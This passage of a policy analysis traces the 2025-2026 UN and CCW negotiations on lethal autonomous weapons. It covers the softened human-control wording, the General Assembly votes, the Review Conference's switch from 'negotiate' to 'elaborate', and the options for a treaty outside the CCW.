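In August the ICRC asked for a new paragraph, 35 bis, to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The Holy See and Sri Lanka called for such a ban on the session's first morning. The adopted report does not appear to include the ban, since when in den Bosch presented its contents, the only prohibitions he mentioned were related to humanitarian law. The limit to objects that are military by nature had already been dropped. The December draft had a looser limit, to "military objects", which was also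 gone by July.

### Human control, from a prohibition to a requirement

The November 2024 draft contained a red line on human control. It prohibited the use of systems without "context-appropriate human judgement and control", the group's compromise term for human involvement that varies with the weapon and the situation. By December 2025 this had become a requirement. Such judgement and control was "needed" to keep the use and effects of the weapons lawful, and states "should" ensure it by several means:

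- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethics;
- limits on types of target, duration, area and number of attacks;
- safeguards against the system significantly changing its own mission parameters;
- timely deactivation or a self-destruct mechanism;
- a defined perimeter, with military objects as the only targets.

The list was fairly demanding, though a manufacturer could have met the point on deactivation by adding a timer to a radar-seeking munition that cannot be recalled after launch. Human Rights Watch objected in January 2026 that the draft did not make clear that a lack of control "warrants a prohibition". An attack without the control needed for lawful use would be unlawful even without a prohibition, but the control needed varies with context, so a government can always argue that it supplied enough somewhere, perhaps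 in the target profile or the crew's training. Human Rights Watch wanted to prohibit systems that "inherently lack" human control, and other states could invoke such a rule against a weapon before anyone had fired it.

*The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The change matters because a commander can exercise such judgement before launch and then have no way to stop the weapon. Some delegations argued that concepts of human control are not part of existing humanitarian law. Pakistan answered that the group should ask whether its safeguards meet the challenges of this century rather than whether the words have appeared in the law before.

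The adopted report kept human control as a requirement. In den Bosch and Türkiye both referred to it as "control and human judgment", a word order that the United Kingdom had openly preferred. The British delegate explained that people exercise judgement, while states apply control measures to their systems. In this order "human" describes only the judgement, which may have helped governments that disliked "human control" to accept the phrase. Türkiye also stated for the record that the references to control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase. It reads paragraph 36(d) as allowing a weapon to act within mission parameters that a human authorised beforehand.

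The reported deletion of human review was probably less drastic than it sounds. If a human had to check every target before the attack, the weapon would hardly be autonomous under paragraph 25. The December draft called only for a human assessment of legal obligations, with particular regard to the effects of the identification, selection and engagement functions. A commander could make that assessment before launch. If the deleted provision grew out of this one, the last session removed a duty to consider in advance how the weapon would select and engage targets, and armies kept the option of using weapons that select their own targets.

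### Reviews, predictability and responsibility

The text on legal reviews became firmer. The December draft used "should" for states' duty to conduct them, and Human Rights Watch complained that this weakened a duty that Article 36 already imposes on many states. By the final evening, paragraph 37 used "must" instead. Türkiye, which has not joined the Additional Protocol, said it would conduct reviews only in line with its own obligations, so the stronger verb may change little for states outside the Protocol.

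The July draft also called for testing in realistic and variable environments. The December draft had included measures against biased data and against "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a machine too readily. Removing the references to design and development especially weakens this part, because many of a weapon's later mistakes come from the training data and target profiles its engineers choose.

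Wording on predictability was added to the text twice and removed both times. Under an early draft, states were to ensure that the effects of these weapons were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for using them. The chair dropped the sentence in December 2025, and Human Rights Watch asked him to restore it. It returned in a different form as paragraph 39(c) of the July draft. The ICRC called that paragraph essential, but it was removed at the last session. According to in den Bosch's summary, the text still requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances.

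That requirement applies more to the people than to the machine, since a crew can understand that its weapon is erratic and still meet it. The July draft's ban on attacks with unforeseeable effects would partly fill the gap, but it applies to particular attacks. A reliability standard would have required states to fix or reject the weapon before fielding it.

The December draft affirmed that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. It required states to investigate possible violations and to keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command. In den Bosch confirmed that the final report includes measures on responsibility and accountability, but these are harder to apply without traceability. If a drone kills a family, investigators can't tell a reckless launch from a software fault without a record of what the drone detected and how it classified the family.

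### Two verdicts on the outcome

In den Bosch called the agreed elements a "monumental result". Sari considers the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough, although he criticises paragraph 25. There is a good case for this view, because the group had ended in deadlock in 2021, and five years later the same governments, including the United States, Russia and China, accepted a common description of the weapons and a requirement of human judgement and control.

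They could do so partly because the report requires so little of them. It has no legal force, and it recommends only that the Review Conference endorse the elements, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and decide by consensus how the group should continue. Russia welcomed the report and in the same speech called its own position on regulating the weapons "unchanged". Türkiye said that the group's work should not serve as a basis for a legally binding instrument.

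Austria found the outcome well below its expectations but still a "solid basis" for negotiating a protocol. Human Rights Watch similarly concluded in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final report does not fully reflect the group's progress but is a sufficient foundation for treaty talks.

Supporters of a treaty can also cite the number of states that accept the group's text as a basis for negotiation. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a tally by the research team of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, puts it at 76, up from 46 at the end of 2025. Seventy of them are CCW parties, a majority of the 128. But these governments endorsed versions from May 2025 up to the draft under discussion on 31 August, before the final cuts. Some may like the adopted text less, although Austria, one of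 the 76, still wants to negotiate from it.

The cuts could be hard to reverse in any such negotiation. Under the same consensus rule, a government that wants "predictable" and "reliable" back will have to persuade the two governments that reportedly struck them out. It will have a chance to try. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the parties agreed in November to start drafting an instrument over the next two years.

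## The General Assembly votes and the November 2026 Review Conference

In the autumn of 2026, governments had to decide twice whether to start negotiating on autonomous weapons. On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee, which decides by vote, called for negotiations by 163 votes to 5. Three weeks later the CCW's Review Conference, where a single party can block a decision, dropped the word "negotiate" from its text in the middle of the night. Four of the five states that had voted no (the United States, Russia, Israel and Belarus) are parties to the CCW, so each could have blocked agreement at the conference. The fifth, North Korea, is not a party.

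### From a request for views to a call for negotiations

The Assembly had adopted three earlier resolutions on the subject, each asking for a little more than the last. The first three votes in this table took place in the full Assembly and the fourth in the First Committee.

| Text | Main request | For, against, abstaining | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (22 December 2023) | A report by the Secretary-General on governments' views | 152, 4, 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
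| 79/62 (2 December 2024) | Informal consultations in New York | 166, 3, 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 80/57 (1 December 2025) | Completion of the expert group's elements "with a view to future negotiations" | 164, 6, 7 | Six states, including the United States and Russia |
| First Committee text (29 October 2026) | Negotiations in the CCW on "an instrument" | 163, 5, 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

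Guterres delivered the report in 2024 and used it to repeat his call for a treaty by 2026. The consultations, which had no power to make decisions, followed over two days in May 2025. They gave a voice to the more than sixty UN members that are outside the CCW and have no say in its decisions. They could also address subjects that the expert group mostly leaves aside, such as arms races and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. According to the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands, the expert group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, attended to explain his mandate.

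Some campaigners hoped that New York would become a second negotiating forum, but the next resolution left the work with the CCW in Geneva. In *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the text of resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly "encourages" further exchanges without scheduling any and asks the CCW parties to finish their elements. It notes the Secretary-General's call for a binding treaty but does not endorse it. The resolution comes closest to a red line in its preamble, which reaffirms the existing rule that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law. The preamble also affirms that human rights law applies to autonomous weapons, but the expert group's report later became narrower on this point.

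Support in the committee votes has been high and roughly flat, at 161 states in 2024, 156 in 2025 and 163 in 2026. This is notable because the 2026 text asked for much more than the 2024 one. Mixing committee and full Assembly totals can suggest a false trend, because delegations that miss the committee vote often record one in the Assembly. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* (Podar, 2024) lists five such delegations, including Botswana and Grenada, whose votes brought the 2024 total to 166. In 2025 the count rose from 156 in the committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, to 164 in the General Assembly's voting record.

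### Why the United States changed its vote

The United States voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 and against those of 2025 and 2026. One possible reason is that resolution 80/57 was the first of the three to mention future negotiations. But it left open whether any instrument would be legally binding, as did the CCW mandate that the United States accepted in 2023.

A change in American policy explains more of the US vote. On the day of the 2025 committee vote, the United States and Russia also opposed two resolutions that asked for closer international scrutiny of military AI, one of which concerned nuclear weapons (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Neither concerned a treaty on autonomous weapons. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, links the American position to the Trump administration's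 2025 National Security Strategy, which promises that the country will dominate autonomous weapons, and to a January 2026 Pentagon memo on speeding up military AI. A government with those aims has little reason to vote for even a mild resolution.

### What 163 votes were for

The operative words of the 2026 text call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". As in the CCW's 2023 mandate, the word "instrument" leaves the legal force open, so a government could vote yes without wanting a treaty. The quotation comes from *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), in a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.

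Counts of firmer commitments are lower. Løvold writes that 130 countries have signalled support for a new treaty, citing the Stop Killer Robots campaign's research team. That figure includes states outside the CCW and counts declared support for a treaty in general, with no commitment to a date or a particular prohibition. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that around 100 countries at the Review Conference backed legally binding rules within a short time. Only 76 had accepted the expert group's text as a basis for negotiating.

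Many UN members were not entitled to take part in the CCW's decision, so the gap between 163 and 100 does not show that some sixty governments withdrew their support. If all 100 were CCW parties, they made up more than three quarters of the convention's 128 parties.

### Two draft mandates

In October 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed the fastest schedule. An expert group would have negotiated for 25 days in 2027, over three sessions, starting from the September elements, and submitted a draft protocol to the CCW's annual meeting that year. The proposal listed no prohibitions of its own, so it would have settled the legal form of the result and left the content to the negotiators. Richard Lennane, a disarmament adviser at the ICRC, told Løvold that the organisation was encouraged to see states preparing mandates for a binding instrument and wanting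 to move quickly.

On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the conference committee responsible for the subject, circulated a compromise. He kept the protocol but moved the deadline to 2028, which would give the technology another year to spread. He proposed fifteen days of negotiation in each of the two years. That was five days more than the seven states had asked for. Stop Killer Robots insisted on one year and warned that a mandate without a specified outcome would be "a meaningless waste of resources". Norway asked for a mandate that covered prohibitions as well as regulations. According to Løvold, the United States and Russia had made clear that they preferred open-ended discussions ending in voluntary guidelines.

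### The dispute over observers

Before anyone could discuss either draft, Russia objected to the rules on who may speak. The European Union has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995, and in recent years it has used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) lists Russia's conditions: all observers, including the ICRC and campaign groups, would speak in one segment at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner", and the whole segment would stop if any party complained of a breach. Ireland called this a prospective veto over what observers say. Germany and other EU members argued that it would let one delegation usurp the president's powers. Britain and the United States also objected.

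Two smaller CCW meetings, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, had already ended on 12 and 13 November without adopting their agendas. On 16 November Russia blocked the agenda of the Review Conference itself, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. The conference had to cancel some of its formal meetings, and much of the bargaining took place in private.

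Russia had done much the same two years before, when the November 2024 annual meeting had to proceed informally for the same reason (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). It also held up meetings on landmines, so its quarrel was probably mainly with the EU rather than with the treaty. The dispute still used up time that supporters of a mandate needed, and it kept observers and cameras away from talks in which a few words mattered a great deal.

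### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

*UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Guterres, in a video message, asked the delegates for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". A clear majority supported Schialer's draft early in the week, and about a dozen states wanted the one-year deadline. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened next.

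By Thursday evening the main parts of the draft were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording they have not agreed on. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". A heavily qualified sentence suggested that the result would mainly clarify or codify existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". On Friday afternoon someone proposed a "framework protocol", but nobody seemed to know what the term meant.

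Supporters of a treaty then gave way in stages, from a framework protocol to a plain protocol, then to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then to the same instrument without the presumption. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which no longer required the instrument to be a treaty. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by half past three. The second phrase comes almost word for word from the CCW's full title, which refers to "Prohibitions or Restrictions" on the use of certain weapons.

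News agencies confirm much of this. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, told AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and had settled for "elaborate". Diplomats told Reuters that delegations had argued for hours over a handful of words, and Reuters attributed the weaker outcome to Russian opposition. Only Løvold reports the loss of "prohibitions and restrictions". Løvold's headline blames both Russia and the United States, but the article describes only Russian objections during the last hours. The American role then is unclear, though Reuters lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the states that opposed binding rules.

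### What the mandate requires

The parties are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapon systems by 2028. The mandate does not require any prohibition or settle whether the instrument will be legally binding. A later CCW meeting would have to adopt it as a protocol, again by consensus, before it could bind the states that accept it.

The word "elaborate" may matter less than the argument over it suggests, and "instrument" does not rule out a binding treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was a binding treaty. In 2002 the CCW parties agreed to negotiate "an instrument" on explosive remnants of war, and a year later they had a binding protocol. But the cybercrime resolution specified a convention from the start, and in 2003 no major power held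 out against a protocol. More importantly, the supporters lost any commitment about the result in November, and they cannot get it back without Russia's consent.

The CCW mandates show some movement. In 2021 the parties told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked for elements of an instrument. They have now asked for the instrument itself, so Russia and the United States can no longer easily argue that drafting one is premature.

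Thöni called the agreement a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament and evidence that multilateral diplomacy can still produce results in a divided world. He also told AFP that the parties should now work out which weapons humanitarian law can forbid and which they should only regulate. This is the two-tier approach, so the president still considers prohibitions possible even though that phrase has been dropped. But if the first tier contains only what humanitarian law already forbids, it will not include the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people.

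Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, also spoke of a "significant achievement", according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but acknowledged that the outcome might be seen as falling short, since Guterres had wanted a binding agreement that year. A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters the outcome was disappointing but "could have been much worse". That seems fair, since the conference might have ended with no mandate at all.

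Campaigners disagree. Stop Killer Robots said the "watered-down mandate" sets no clear path to a binding instrument, and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, argued that the delay puts civilians at risk while armies are already using the technology. The outcome also falls short of the ICRC's request for a mandate to negotiate binding rules quickly. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said the parties had merely postponed the problem for two years. The criticism has force because a weak mandate can give hesitant governments a respectable reason to refuse any other process until 2028.

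### A treaty outside the CCW

Two days before the conference opened, Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare a parallel process modelled on the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions. After the previous Review Conference failed in 2021, Amnesty International UK had reported that campaigners were considering a separate process, and ministers from Austria and New Zealand were calling for new law. Five years later, both countries were among the seven still asking the CCW for a mandate. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* notes that regional meetings from Latin America to Africa have called for regulation, but no group of states has opened treaty negotiations outside the CCW.

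Cluster munitions are the closest precedent. These weapons scatter small bombs over a wide area, and many of the bombs fail to explode on impact but can go off later when somebody picks them up. In November 2006, a CCW Review Conference could not agree to negotiate on them. Norway invited willing governments to Oslo the following February, and they adopted a complete ban in May 2008. The CCW continued to negotiate a weaker protocol until the talks collapsed in 2011. The new mandate therefore does not prevent a parallel process, and governments that want one need not wait until 2028 to see whether the CCW reaches an agreement.

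Governments negotiated the treaty banning nuclear weapons through the General Assembly, which voted in 2016 to convene a conference. The conference adopted the text in July 2017 with 122 votes. Governments could do the same for autonomous weapons if enough of them wanted to, but the 163 votes in October do not show that they do. Those votes were for negotiations in the CCW, and some governments may have voted yes because Russia and the United States would take part.

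The main objection to all three models is that the leading military powers stay out. The United States, Russia and China have joined none of the three treaties, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban. Defenders answer that a treaty can create a stigma that also influences states outside it. The United States barely used anti-personnel mines for three decades after 1991, although it never joined the mine ban. But the stigma has limits in wartime. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and approved sending anti-personnel mines the next year.

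States can also leave a treaty after joining it, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states recently did with the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian invasion. Swissinfo cites these withdrawals as a setback for humanitarian disarmament generally. Poland and the Baltic states have also sponsored the American-led draft articles, which would permit any autonomous weapon that can comply with existing law. They would be unlikely to give up such weapons in a treaty that Russia had not joined, and Ukraine would have even less reason to do so.

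A treaty's value would therefore depend heavily on the second-tier military powers. Britain, France and Germany belong to both the landmine and cluster-munition treaties, so those bans cover large armies and arms manufacturers. All three have stayed out of the nuclear ban, which has not changed any nuclear arsenal. If they joined a treaty on autonomous weapons, their companies could not build the prohibited kinds, and allied forces would have to plan joint operations around the ban. Without them, the treaty would mostly bind states that were unlikely to field the weapons soon.

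Governments negotiating outside the CCW could at least write the rules that the CCW's consensus rule has blocked, above all a ban on weapons that target people. The CCW has the advantage that Russia and the United States take part, but this matters little unless a protocol would restrain them. After the deletions of September and November, they seem unlikely to accept any restraint that the law does not already impose.
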